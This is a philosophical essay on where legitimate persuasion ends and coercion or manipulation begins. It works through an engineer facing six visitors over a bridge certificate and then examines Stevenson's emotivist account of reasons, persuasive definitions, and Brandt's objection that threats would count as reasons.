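# Reasons, threats and pressure: where legitimate persuasion ends

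## Ways of changing someone's mind

In everyday use, persuasion is anything one person says or does to get another to think, feel or act differently. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds. Rational persuasion uses evidence and argument that the hearer can examine and reject. Coercion uses force or threats. Manipulation is the usual name for much of what falls between the two. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with ten everyday examples, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgment.

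The kind of influence a person was under can affect whether she has consented to something and how much others may blame her for it. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* explains that a patient who agrees to a medical procedure because of coercion has not validly consented, and that a person who damages someone's property under coercion normally carries little or no blame. Philosophers were late to study these kinds of influence in detail. Charles Stevenson published his account of how reasons work on attitudes in 1944, and the modern discussion of coercion goes back largely to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. Ordinary manipulation was hardly a subject in its own right until recently. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest sustained treatments in a 1986 book about informed consent in medicine.

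Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a new road bridge is safe to open. The bridge stays shut unless she certifies that it is safe. Before she decides, six people come to see her.

- An inspector hands her a report on the bridge, with the load tests and a measurement for every weld. The results are good.
- Her employer tells her that he will dismiss her unless she signs.
- A director of the firm offers her a promotion if she signs.
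- The contractor who built the bridge weeps in her office. He will lose his livelihood if it stays shut.
- An older colleague lays photographs on her desk of a bridge that collapsed years ago, with the cars still in the river.
- A lawyer she knows mentions that the regulator prosecutes engineers who sign false certificates.

The inspector's results favour signing, and the employer, the director and the contractor all want her signature. The colleague and the lawyer want her to be careful, and they may well stop her from signing if she already has doubts. Most people would be comfortable with the inspector's visit but uncomfortable with the employer's. They would probably disagree about the tears and the photographs.

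### Belief, attitude and verdict

Any of these visits might affect what the engineer does, but they do not all change the same thing in her. A belief is about how things are, for example that the welds are sound. An attitude is a state of being for or against something, such as approval or desire. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to action. Stevenson separated them with a chess example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. An expert opens weakly against a novice, and an onlooker cannot tell from the move alone whether he believes it is strong or knows it is weak and is being charitable. But whether he uses the opening will change with his desire to win if his beliefs stay fixed, and with his beliefs about the opening if his desire stays fixed.

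The engineer's signature, like the chess move, depends on both what she wants and what she believes. If she is set on certifying only safe bridges, she signs or refuses according to what she believes about the welds. If she is sure the welds are bad, she might still sign or refuse according to how much she wants to keep her job. Her signature is a verdict, like a judge's declared decision. It is an act rather than a belief or an attitude, and it can differ from what she believes. Faden, Beauchamp and King, whose case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe a patient whose doctor has made it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that taking it is the best course, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. Anyone who knew only that he had agreed would think he had no doubts.

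The inspector changes what the engineer believes about the bridge, and her attitude and signature follow from that belief without further pushing. His report is evidence, a consideration that bears on whether a claim is true, in this case the claim that the bridge is safe.

The employer gives her no evidence about the bridge, so if she thought the welds were poor before he came in, she still thinks so after he leaves. He has changed a belief about her own future, and this shifts the balance of her attitudes. She is still against certifying a bad bridge, but now she is also afraid of losing her job. Stevenson thought that people could disagree with themselves in much this way. If the fear is stronger, she signs without changing her opinion of the bridge. The director's offer works the same way, through hope instead of fear. But the offer may also change her opinion of the bridge, because few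 people like to think they are for sale, and she might talk herself into believing the welds are sound.

The contractor works on her attitude directly. She pities him, and signing starts to look like a kindness.

The photographs are harder to classify. If the collapsed bridge had the same design as this one, or its steel came from the same supplier, they are evidence. If it was a different kind of bridge, she learns nothing about this one from them, but they make vivid a danger she had known only as a number. She might then recheck the calculations, in which case a change of attitude would have led her to a better-founded belief.

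A lawyer can change an engineer's belief about the penalties for certifying a bridge. That should make little difference to her if she has checked the bridge and found it sound, because the regulator prosecutes only false certificates. Her employer, however, penalizes any refusal to certify, whatever state the bridge is in.

This report uses the following working definitions, although philosophers dispute nearly all of them. A threat is a declared intention to make someone worse off unless she complies, and an offer is a declared intention to make her better off if she does. The employer makes a threat. The director makes an offer, which is also a bribe because it buys a judgment that the engineer owes on other grounds. A warning is a statement that something bad will follow from a choice, where the speaker does not bring it about to secure compliance. Coercion is getting someone to do something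 by a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative, so whether the employer coerces the engineer may depend on how easily she could find other work. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, although it is doubtful whether all such influence deserves the name. Some philosophers think manipulation works by bypassing reason, and others think it works by trickery or by pressure.

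Whether a statement is a threat or a warning can depend entirely on who says it. A lawyer who tells an engineer that "violators will be prosecuted" is only giving a warning. If the regulator put the same words on a notice, they would be a threat, even though the engineer would face the same court in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* includes the phrase among its examples of threats. Scott Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that threats and warnings differ morally even when both are false. In his view, a credible bluff is likely to be a different and worse wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source.

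### Why effectiveness is no guide

Whether an influence is acceptable does not depend on whether it works. The inspector's two-hundred-page report may leave the engineer as doubtful as before, while the employer gets her signature with a one-sentence threat. The threat's success does not make it an argument, and the report is still evidence even if she was too tired to read it. Stevenson counted as a reason any factual statement that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt objected that "we think some persuasive beliefs are distinctly irrelevant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy from a 1950 article). Whether or not the objection is fair to Stevenson, it seems right about how people ordinarily judge influences.

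A good result is also a poor test of whether persuasion was legitimate. If an engineer certifies a sound bridge only because someone threatened her, the certificate is true. But she would have certified a cracked bridge too, so a driver who learned about the threat would have little reason to rely on the certificate.

A cruder rule against all emotional appeals would exclude graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking or of texting while driving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such pictures are not obviously manipulative even when viewers learn nothing new from them. The collapse photographs seem similar. Kiener gives two examples that challenge a rule against threats. One employer tells a worker he will fire her unless she does her duties, and another tells her he will fire her unless she sleeps with him. The penalty is identical, but only the second demand is an outrage.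 The engineer's employer could properly have told her that he would dismiss her if she did not inspect the bridge.

### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

Part of the difficulty is that the word "reason" has more than one use. If an engineer signs a document because she is afraid of losing her job, her fear is a reason in the sense that it explains why she signed. It does not follow that her fear justified signing. A justifying reason, which philosophers call a normative reason, is in T. M. Scanlon's phrase "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing something, whether or not it moves anyone.

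The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a case similar to the engineer's. A Chancellor, the minister in charge of public finances, introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be what motivates her. But if she is corrupt and introduces the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, the benefit to his company explains why she acts without being a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce it.

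That verdict depends heavily on the words "as Chancellor". An engineer with rent to pay surely has some reason to care about her job, so the threat of dismissal may give her some normative reason to sign the certificate. A reason can count in favour of an action and still be outweighed. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it will cause may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. Perhaps the prospect of losing her job counts a little in favour of signing, all things considered, but the certificate is about the safety of the bridge, which the threat does not improve.

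A belief can explain what a hearer does without justifying it, even when the hearer has no idea that anything is wrong. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it, since Desdemona is innocent.

In a variant of this case, a clever forgery replaces the inspector's report. The engineer is then in a much milder version of Othello's position, because she reads the report carefully and signs on what looks like good evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether her action is justified. Some hold that this depends only on the facts about the bridge, and others that it depends on her own perspective, including what she reasonably believes. On either view, the forger has wronged her and the honest inspector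 has not, even though she might not be able to tell the two visits apart.

### Where the line might fall

Whenever someone has to give a verdict in which other people have a stake, as in a court or on an examination board, the question arises of what makes some of these influences legitimate and others not. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method of overseeing AI systems that depends on the answer, because two systems argue before a human judge and each tries to win the verdict. Whether an influence is legitimate might depend on its content, how it works on the hearer's mind, the speaker's power, or the rules of the exchange.

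The inspector and the employer differ clearly in content, since he talks about the bridge and the employer talks about her job. Someone who draws the line by content will accept anything relevant, meaning anything that bears on the question at issue, however little it affects the person who must answer it. This rules out the dismissal, the promotion and the tears. The lawyer's remark is a harder case, because it has nothing to do with the welds yet seems harmless, even helpful.

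A philosopher who looks at the route asks how the influence reaches the engineer's decision. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that manipulation does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The contractor's tears fit this description well if they make her skim the bad figures. The threat of dismissal does not, because an engineer who adds up her savings and her rent, estimates her chances of another job and then signs has reasoned clearly. Raz himself distinguished coercion from manipulation for this reason, so the route can be at most part of the answer.

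Unlike the contractor, the employer also has the power to carry out what he says. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson observes that most recent philosophers, beginning with Nozick, have explained coercion by how a demand changes the victim's situation. Anderson's own account, as Kiener summarizes it, starts with the coercer, who uses a significant difference in power to constrain what the other person can do. Power is not always suspect, though. The regulator probably has more of it than the employer, and hardly anyone objects when a regulator prosecutes an engineer for a false certificate.

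The rules of the exchange are the remaining candidate. People routinely make threats and offers when they bargain over pay, and it would not be odd for a director to offer the engineer a promotion for taking on a harder job. The same promotion becomes a bribe when he offers it for a safety certificate. His power over her career is the same in both cases, but the kind of exchange may have changed, and with it what each can properly offer or threaten.

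According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding has proposed that persuaders in a deliberative democracy may not appeal to reasons they do not accept or to emotions they do not share. The condition on emotions would rule out a contractor's rehearsed tears but allow tears of real desperation. That may be sensible for citizens arguing about how to spend public money, but an engineer with a bridge to certify might want stricter rules, and she would then need to explain what the rules are for.

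## Stevenson's account of reasons and persuasion

Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) wanted to describe how people argue about what is good or right, and how such arguments end. He treated how people ought to argue as a separate question and proposed no rules for persuaders. An American, he went to Cambridge to study English literature but turned to philosophy after getting to know G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he became a central figure in emotivism, the theory that people use moral language to express and evoke attitudes rather than, or as well as, to describe things. He set out the theory in a 1937 article, "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms", later collected in his *Facts and Values* (1963), and at greater length in his book *Ethics and Language* (1944).

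In one of the article's examples, a munitions maker declares that war is a good thing. If he meant only that he approved of war, people would readily believe him and he would have no need to get excited. If he meant that most people approved of it, he would have to concede once someone proved that they did not. Instead he would probably insist all the harder, because he is trying to make people approve of war. Stevenson compared earlier theories of moral language to describing a desert, and his own to irrigating it. He added that he was describing the munitions maker's use of the word "good", not recommending it.

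### Two kinds of disagreement

In Stevenson's terms, two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, and in attitude when they have attitudes that cannot both be satisfied. In either case, he supposed, they are not content to leave the difference alone. Doctors who dispute the cause of an illness disagree in belief. Friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude. A disagreement about what attitudes people have is a disagreement in belief. If one man thinks most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks they will not, they disagree only in belief, and both may detest the tax.

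Stevenson's fullest example, from an essay he wrote in 1941, is a dispute over pay. A union representative says a company's workers ought to earn more, and a company representative says they ought not. The two may well disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, or whether the company could raise wages and still make a profit. But they also disagree in attitude, since the union is for higher wages and the company is against them. Stevenson thought the disagreement in attitude dominates the argument.

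The disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even though it is true, because it is unlikely to change either side's attitude to wages now. The disagreement in attitude also determines when the argument is over. If the company comes to favour higher wages, the union will stop pressing its figures on the cost of living, whether or not the company accepts them. If the two sides agree on every fact but the company still opposes the rise, neither will think the dispute is settled. They might then look for further facts, play on each other's emotions, agree to let an arbitrator decide, or give up on peaceful means.

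Stevenson also argued that moral agreement requires agreement in attitude, in a passage from *Ethics and Language* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a man tells his critics that they have fully persuaded him that what he did was wrong, and that this makes him more in favour of doing it again. They would hardly believe that he agreed with them, because they had been trying to make him disapprove of his action and he still approves of it.

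The argument is persuasive for this man, but it may not apply to everyone. Brand Blanshard, an early critic, pointed out that someone who condemns an animal's suffering with great feeling one week can repeat the remark the next week with almost no feeling and mean the same thing. Stevenson has a partial answer, because he thought of attitudes as dispositions to help or hinder something, and a person can be disposed to prevent suffering without feeling anything at the moment. This answer would not account for someone who has stopped caring but still thinks the suffering was bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such objections among the more serious ones to his theory.

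If moral disputes depend on attitudes, complete agreement about the facts may not end them. Stevenson imagined two people arguing about whether a public dole, a payment to the unemployed, would be good. They learn all its consequences but still disagree, because one is naturally sympathetic and the other cold, or one is poor and the other rich. He did not claim to know how often this happens. He thought it useful to assume, as a working assumption, that shared beliefs will bring shared attitudes, because this keeps people looking for mistakes, but he saw no evidence that it is always true. Yale University denied him tenure after the book came out, apparently because he had concluded that some moral disputes might be impossible to settle by reason.

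### How a reason works

Stevenson's best-known definition of a reason, from *Ethics and Language*, is "any statement about any matter of fact which any speaker considers likely to alter ...". The statement doesn't have to be true, and it doesn't have to be one that should alter anyone's attitude or that succeeds in doing so. Stevenson wrote that whether it supports the speaker's judgment depends on whether the hearer believes it and whether that belief affects her attitudes. It is a reason either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this may seem a very surprising account of a reason for an attitude.

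The definition fits a little awkwardly with what he said about the wage dispute, where a fact was relevant if it was actually likely to change someone's attitude. In the book, the speaker only has to consider this likely. A company representative who cites the wages of fifty years ago, wrongly expecting them to change the union's attitude, has therefore given a reason, though an irrelevant one.

Stevenson's example of a child and a live coal shows how a reason works. The child no longer wants to touch the coal once he believes that it will burn him. Before anyone warns him, he is drawn to the coal's glow and also dislikes pain, but his dislike of pain has no bearing on the coal. The warning gives him a belief that connects them, and the dislike, which the speaker did not have to create, now outweighs his attraction to the glow. In the book Stevenson called beliefs intermediaries between attitudes.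 Through a new belief, a person sees that something she was for or against is connected to something else she cares about, so that several of her attitudes act together and modify one another.

A speaker therefore has to know something about the hearer's existing attitudes to choose a good reason, or at least an effective one. In the 1937 article, one friend wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert. The first says that a Greta Garbo film is showing, because he knows that his friend admires her. The second replies that Arturo Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each has given a reason in Stevenson's sense. Neither reason would persuade someone who had no interest in film stars or Beethoven.

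Some reasons are logically connected to a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Stevenson's example of a man, here called Smith, who says that unemployment payments would be a good policy but disapproves of any policy that weakens people's sense of independence. Jones replies that the payments would weaken it. Stevenson used a rough model of moral language, which he called the first pattern of analysis, to show why this creates a logical problem for Smith. In this model, "This is good" means something like "I approve of this; do so as well."

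Only the first half of the model, which describes the speaker, can be true or false. The second half is a kind of command. If Smith believes Jones and still disapproves of everything that weakens independence, he must admit that he disapproves of the payments. But this contradicts the first half of what he said, that he approves of them. He can resolve the contradiction by disputing Jones's claim about the effects of the payments, by making an exception to his general disapproval, or by withdrawing his judgment.

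In a similar example, a speaker says that it is always wrong to break a promise, and his opponent points out that the speaker regards many broken promises "without the least disapproval". If this is true, the speaker cannot consistently keep his judgment, and he will probably weaken it to the claim that most broken promises are wrong.

Stevenson came to doubt the model. It has the odd consequence that a full justification of "This is good" would have to include evidence that the speaker really approves, which would make moral argument partly an inquiry into the speaker's own psychology. Satris (1987), in *Reasons and Persuasion*, notes that Stevenson had given up this part of the first pattern by the time of *Facts and Values*. The example of the payments does not depend on it entirely, because Stevenson also had a second pattern, in which "good" partly describes the thing itself. If Smith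 uses "a good policy" to mean, in part, one that leaves people's independence intact, Jones has contradicted him directly. Satris adds that opponents can also use logic against a person who professes a general principle, by showing him that a particular case falls under it.

Most reasons, however, are connected to a judgment only by psychology. In one of Stevenson's examples, again given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an opponent of a tax bill says that it will weigh heavily on poor people while the rich will hardly notice it. She relies on her listeners to dislike that consequence, but they could accept what she says and still support the bill without contradicting themselves.

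Other speakers appeal to motives. Smith admires the way someone treats an elderly friend, until Jones tells him that the person is after an inheritance. The friend still receives the same help, but Smith will probably stop admiring the person. Speakers can also try to change an attitude by explaining where it came from. In another of Stevenson's cases, a speaker says that people came to disapprove of extramarital sex because they wanted a stable family life for children, and that effective birth control has since changed the circumstances. The hearer may or may not think this is a good enough reason to change her mind.

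The last of these cases is an appeal to authority. A speaker who wants schools to emphasize the humanities quotes Aristotle, who thought it unworthy of free people to look for usefulness everywhere. The claim that Aristotle held this view is factual, so quoting him counts as a reason under Stevenson's definition, but the quotation's effect depends on how much the hearer respects Aristotle's opinion about education. The definition covers any factual statement that a speaker expects to have an effect, so it does not distinguish this appeal from a study of what pupils learn, which one might think gives stronger support.

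### Persuasion in Stevenson's sense

Stevenson called giving reasons a rational method of changing attitudes. He called the chief alternative persuasion, using the term in a technical sense much narrower than the everyday one. Persuasion in this sense depends on "the sheer, direct emotional impact of words". He had in mind the emotional force of particular words, but also rhythm, metaphor, tone of voice, gesture and the speaker's rapport with an audience. Unlike someone giving a reason, a speaker using persuasion does not try to change attitudes by first changing a belief.

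Words can have this effect because many of them carry what Stevenson called emotive meaning, a tendency to express or evoke feelings that has built up over the history of their use. A word's emotive meaning can be largely independent of what the word describes. In his example, a bored guest tells his hostess that he thoroughly enjoyed the party. The guest said something he believed to be false and meant her to believe it, which is the usual definition of a lie. But hardly anyone would tell him that he had "lied", except with a smile, because the word is too strong a reproach for the occasion.

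Calling an act "courageous" is persuasion in this sense when everyone present already knows that the person acted in spite of fear. The speaker adds no new fact but encourages them to admire the act. Similarly, a speaker who is asked why an act was right, and answers that it was a duty, has mostly repeated himself with another approving word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream", though King gave reasons as well when he described particular injustices. Most speeches and most moral judgments combine persuasion with reasons. Stevenson thought that the emotional force of a word like "better" is usually just enough to start an argument, and that reasons do far more to resolve it.

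Reasons can run out, as in the dispute about the dole, where the two people already agree about all the consequences and the sympathetic one has no further facts to offer. He can still describe the sufferings of the poor with so much feeling that his opponent begins to share his sympathy. Even if the description is accurate, it counts as persuasion because it does not work by telling the opponent anything he did not know.

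Stevenson gave most attention to a kind of persuasion that looks like a claim about what a word means. In a persuasive definition, a speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its emotional force, in order to redirect people's attitudes. His 1938 essay on the subject describes an imaginary community where "cultured" at first means only "widely read and acquainted with the arts". People admire these qualities, so the word becomes a compliment. They then start to use it for people who have only some of the qualities, and its meaning grows vague. Finally, someone who thinks reading and museums are overrated announces that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Nobody had used the word in quite that sense before, but anyone who accepts the definition will start to give sensitive people the admiration that used to go to well-read ones. Stevenson observed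 that the change works partly because hearers don't notice it, and so don't become self-conscious about being influenced.

In *Ethics and Language*, Stevenson turned the example into a conversation. One man says that a friend of theirs is not cultured, because he has had little formal education and speaks ungrammatically. The other admits all this but replies that in "the true and full sense" culture means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which their friend has in abundance. The two men agree about what their friend is like but disagree about whether to admire him, and the second man's definition is an attempt to settle that disagreement.

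Words such as "true" and "real" are often a sign of a persuasive definition. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" used a narrow definition of "poet" to lower people's opinion of him. The director who wants the bridge open could try this on the engineer by telling her that true safety means a town whose ambulances can reach the hospital. She would have learned nothing about the welds, but if she accepted the definition, she might feel better about calling the bridge safe.

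### Validity, praise and blame

Stevenson said that a reason need not be "valid". When a reason is logically related to a judgment, as with the unemployment payments, ordinary logic shows whether someone has contradicted himself. When people disagree about the facts they cite, they can check those facts by scientific methods, which he believed to be the only rational methods for supporting beliefs. Neither test applies to the step from a belief to an attitude. In the 1937 article, Stevenson compared this step to the relation between a command and the reason for it. If someone says "close the door" and adds "we'll catch cold", few people would call the second remark inductive evidence for the first. A hearer who believes she will catch cold but leaves the door open because she likes fresh air has made no mistake in logic.

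Stevenson left out of his theory any broader kind of validity that some of these steps would have and others would lack, because to say which ways of changing attitudes people ought to use is itself a moral judgment. By such a standard, the step from the burden on the poor to opposing the tax might be valid, for example, and the one from Aristotle's opinion to the school timetable invalid. Brandt aimed his objection about irrelevant beliefs at this gap, and Stevenson replied in 1950.

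For the same reason, Stevenson did not use "rational" as a term of praise or "persuasive" as a term of blame. Satris argues that "rational" and "valid" carry no emotive meaning in Stevenson's usage, and that Stevenson could just as well have called rational methods "descriptive". Satris is disagreeing with the philosopher Henry Aiken, who thought that Stevenson wanted to keep the favourable associations of these words for logic and science.

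Stevenson's remarks about emotional influence support this reading. He saw "no reason to scorn" the appeal to sympathy in the argument about the dole, because people's personalities can grow only through such contact with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes in his category of persuasion both King's speech and Jim Jones, the cult leader who talked hundreds of his followers into suicide. Stevenson could condemn Jones as strongly as anyone, but he would then be making a moral judgment of his own. Critics found this hard to accept, and G. J. Warnock complained that emotivism made moral discourse a matter "not of reasons but of efficacious manipulation".

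Stevenson may not have been quite as neutral as Satris suggests. In the essay with the wage dispute, he wrote of people reconciling their attitudes "in a rational, permanent way, rather than by rhapsody or exhortation". That sounds like a preference, but it may be only a prediction, since he also thought that emotional force alone seldom changes an attitude for long.

### Force, bribes and spoken threats

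Stevenson defined both reason and persuasion as ways of using language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was not concerned with nonlinguistic means of changing attitudes, such as physical force, bribery and physical seduction. He made a similar division in his 1937 article, where he wrote that people influence one another's morals to an enormous extent by means that have "nothing to do with physical force or material reward". He also wrote that weaker people find it hard to disobey the commands of forceful personalities "quite apart from fears of consequences".

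It is easy to see why Stevenson put a blow or an envelope of cash on the other side of the line. A threat of a blow is harder to place because someone has to say or write it, and most bribes also begin with an offer in words. None of the examples of reasons that the Encyclopedia takes from *Ethics and Language* is a threat. The wage dispute could naturally have included one, since unions threaten strikes and companies threaten dismissals, but Stevenson mentioned only that the two sides might give up hope of a peaceable settlement.

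Stevenson discussed a speaker who wants to stop a man from stealing. She may point out the consequences, and if she thinks it will work, she may also make "vivid to him how others will disapprove of him". Stevenson called such considerations reasons that support her judgment. Since disapproval is a kind of penalty, he was willing to count the prospect of a penalty as a reason, at least where the speaker is only reporting how others will react.

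### The engineer's six visitors

The inspector gives the engineer a reason because his report changes her attitude to signing by changing her beliefs about the welds. If she has said that she will certify any bridge that passes its load tests, his reason is also logically related to her judgment.

The employer tells her what will happen if she refuses to sign. This is a statement about a matter of fact, and he considers it likely to alter her attitude to signing, so by Stevenson's definition he has given her a reason, even if he is bluffing. If she believes him, her wish to keep her job begins to count in favour of signing the certificate, much as the child's dislike of pain counted against the coal. The director's offer of promotion and the lawyer's remark about prosecution are reasons too. The director's offer is still a reason if "bribery" lies outside the theory, provided that Stevenson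 meant to exclude only the handing over of the reward.

On Stevenson's account, the contractor's visit involves both reasons and persuasion. When he says that he will lose his livelihood, he gives her a reason, because he states a fact that he expects to move her. His tears count as persuasion as long as they accompany what he says, since Stevenson lists pleading tones and dramatic gestures among the means of persuasion.

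The older colleague gives her a reason if he tells her that the collapsed bridge had the same design as hers. If she learns nothing new from the photographs, they affect her only through emotion. That is persuasion, or as close to it as a picture can come, since the theory is about words. The employer's threat counts as a rational method, as do the inspector's measurements.

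## The objection that threats count as reasons

In 1950 Richard Brandt described a man who comes to disapprove of socialized medicine (health care that the government runs or pays for) because he realizes his favourite club would throw him out for saying anything in its favour. Brandt complained that Stevenson's theory makes the thought of being thrown out "as ethically relevant a consideration as any other he might have thought of". Most people would say that patients who cannot afford a doctor, or long waits for an operation, have something to do with socialized medicine and that the man's club does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the objection from irrelevant reasons.

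If the club's secretary puts the point to the man directly, it becomes a threat, and the objection runs like this:

1. A reason is any factual statement that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes.
2. "Approve of this and we will expel you" is a factual statement, and the secretary considers it likely to alter the man's attitude.
3. So the secretary has given the man a reason to disapprove of socialized medicine.
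4. But what the secretary said has no bearing on whether socialized medicine is a good policy.
5. So anyone who starts from premise 1 will count as reasons some statements that are irrelevant to the question.

The secretary's announcement can be true or false, since he could be bluffing, even though he is announcing an intention rather than describing the world. That answers one possible doubt about the second premise. Brandt's own version doesn't need a secretary. The man only has to think of the expulsion, or a friend could mention it out of kindness. So the difficulty extends beyond threats to any belief that moves people without bearing on the matter at hand.

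The five steps are consistent as long as "reason" keeps Stevenson's sense, since he never said that a reason had to be a good one. To show that Stevenson made an error, Brandt needs the further premise that, on Stevenson's theory, whatever moves a person is relevant. Brandt had some grounds for this premise, because Stevenson had judged relevance in the wage dispute by likely effect, and the prospect of losing one's friends at the club is probably more likely to change an attitude than a table of waiting times.

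H. J. McCloskey made a similar point in 1969 with more violent examples. According to Allan's *A Defence of Emotivism* (2015), McCloskey went through Stevenson's categories of reasons and concluded that some of them influence only what people do. McCloskey argued that if those count as reasons, so do threats and even torture that consists of statements, such as telling a man that his wife and children are being killed. Allan answers that Stevenson would have counted these as ethical reasons only to the extent that they redirect moral attitudes.

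Allan's answer would deal with many threats, including the one to the engineer, who may sign without changing her attitude to unsafe bridges. It doesn't deal with the club, because Brandt's man really comes to disapprove. Stevenson couldn't easily say that the man is only pretending, because a man who spends years campaigning against a policy out of fear is disposed to hinder it, and that is all Stevenson's idea of an attitude requires.

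### Causal and logical relevance

The thought of expulsion is causally relevant to the man's disapproval, meaning that it helps cause the disapproval. Brandt contrasted this with logical relevance, which he defined in a passage quoted in the notes to *Reasons and Persuasion*. A factual statement is logically relevant to a judgment about an action if we can infer from it, at least with probability, something about how ethically satisfactory the action is that we could not infer from the statement's denial.

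In the club example, one could conclude the same things about socialized medicine whether the members would expel the man for approving of it or would not care. But most people would draw different conclusions about the policy depending on whether more infants survive where the government pays for their care.

However, they would draw those conclusions because they already assume that it is good for infants to survive. Without such an assumption, neither statement implies anything about whether the policy is good. Brandt's own example was a theory that defines "right" as "conducive to the survival of society". Under that definition, a fact about what helps society survive does entail a judgment about what is right. Satris comments that persuasive definitions make facts logically relevant in this way. But an emotivist who regards the definition as a disguised recommendation can hardly use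 it to explain why the infants are relevant to the question and the club isn't.

Stevenson allowed that a remark can be logically related to a judgment through a principle the hearer already accepts, but this doesn't exclude the club secretary's threat either. If a man announces that he disapproves of anything that might make him lose his membership, the secretary's remark is logically related to his judgment, just as Jones's remark about unemployment payments was to Smith's.

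Stevenson regarded this openness as a strength of his theory. In *The emotive conception of ethics and its cognitive implications* (1950), published in the same issue as Brandt's paper, he argued that most rival theories are too restrictive about which facts can matter. If "good" simply meant "promoting survival", then only an action's effect on survival would bear on whether it was good, and everything else people mention in moral arguments would be irrelevant. The emotivist lets people bring any fact to the discussion, but therefore has no definition that would exclude threats.

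### Keeping threats out of the theory

An emotivist might say that threats and bribes were never part of the subject. Stevenson offers some support for this, though his readers classify these methods differently. The Encyclopedia places force and bribery outside the theory because they are nonlinguistic, while Allan quotes a passage from *Ethics and Language* that lists "use of material rewards and punishments" among non-rational methods.

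Neither reading settles how to classify a spoken threat, because announcing a punishment is different from using one. If a club threatens to expel a man and the threat succeeds, the club doesn't have to expel him. He changes his attitude because he believes a statement. According to Allan, Stevenson considered a method non-rational to the extent that it goes beyond a dispassionate statement of beliefs. But the club's secretary can make the threat dispassionately, without raising his voice or using loaded words. He could show the man the minutes of the meetings at which the club expelled other members.

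An emotivist who refuses to call this a reason cannot call it persuasion in Stevenson's sense either, because it does not depend on the emotional force of words. A true, unemotional threat therefore fits neither of Stevenson's classes. He could have added a third class for coercive statements, but he would then have had to explain how the secretary's remark differs from the warning to the child about the live coal. Both hearers learn that something they were drawn to will lead to something they dislike. The secretary, unlike the person who warns the child, can decide whether the bad consequence follows. That difference seems important, but it is a fact about the speaker, and Stevenson based his division on what happens in the hearer.

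McCloskey also thought Stevenson would have to count brainwashing and subliminal influence as reasons. Allan replies that these are methods of influence rather than statements of belief, so they are not reasons in Stevenson's sense, even if someone uses statements to carry them out. The secretary's threat is harder to exclude because the man can understand it, check it and think about it for as long as he likes.

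### Stevenson's reply and Brandt's rejoinder

Stevenson answered Brandt later the same year. He wrote that calling a reason relevant sometimes means that it ought to make a difference to a judgment. In that sense, most people will agree that the expulsion is irrelevant, because they feel that the man's view of socialized medicine ought not to depend on it. But anyone who says this is making her own judgment about how the man reached his view. Stevenson thought such judgments important, but they fell outside his specialized task, which was "only to understand what goes on in ethics".

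This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Stevenson can reject the premise that whatever moves a person is relevant, because he can accept both the psychological claim that the thought of expulsion moved the man and the moral judgment that it ought not to have. He could also have told the man that he was being a coward without contradicting his own theory.

According to Allan, critics have often missed Stevenson's distinction between a good reason and one that succeeds. McCloskey took Stevenson to mean that the two are the same, because Stevenson had written that whether a reason supports a judgment depends on its effect on the hearer. Allan reads "supports" there as meaning only that the reason succeeds, not that it is good. Stevenson spent a chapter of *Ethics and Language* arguing that to recommend one method of moral argument over another is usually "to moralize about the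 ways of moralists". In the same book he rejected the suggestion that one method is as good as another "so long as it impresses people".

Stevenson's reply does not explain what relevance is. He says that most people would call the expulsion irrelevant, but he does not say what they have in common when they call it that, or how they would decide a less obvious case. Suppose a doctor opposes socialized medicine because it will halve her income. Some people would dismiss this as self-interest, and others would say that what doctors earn is part of what the policy does. Stevenson could describe the two sides as having different attitudes to her reason, but he could not say, as part of his theory, what either side should look at to find out whether it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that he did not deal with this in detail.

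Brandt's rejoinder, "Stevenson's Defense of the Emotive Theory", questioned the little that Stevenson had said about it. In a 1957 essay, Brandt argued that if there is no objective and scientific relevance in ethics, we cannot say that people are mistaken. The man in the club seems to illustrate this. He is right that the club would expel him, and he has not contradicted himself, so if all mistakes are mistakes of fact or logic, he has made none. Satris objects that this assumes what Brandt needs to prove, namely that people can be wrong only through factual, scientific error. An emotivist will sincerely say that the man is wrong, but will be expressing disapproval of how he formed his view rather than reporting a factual error.

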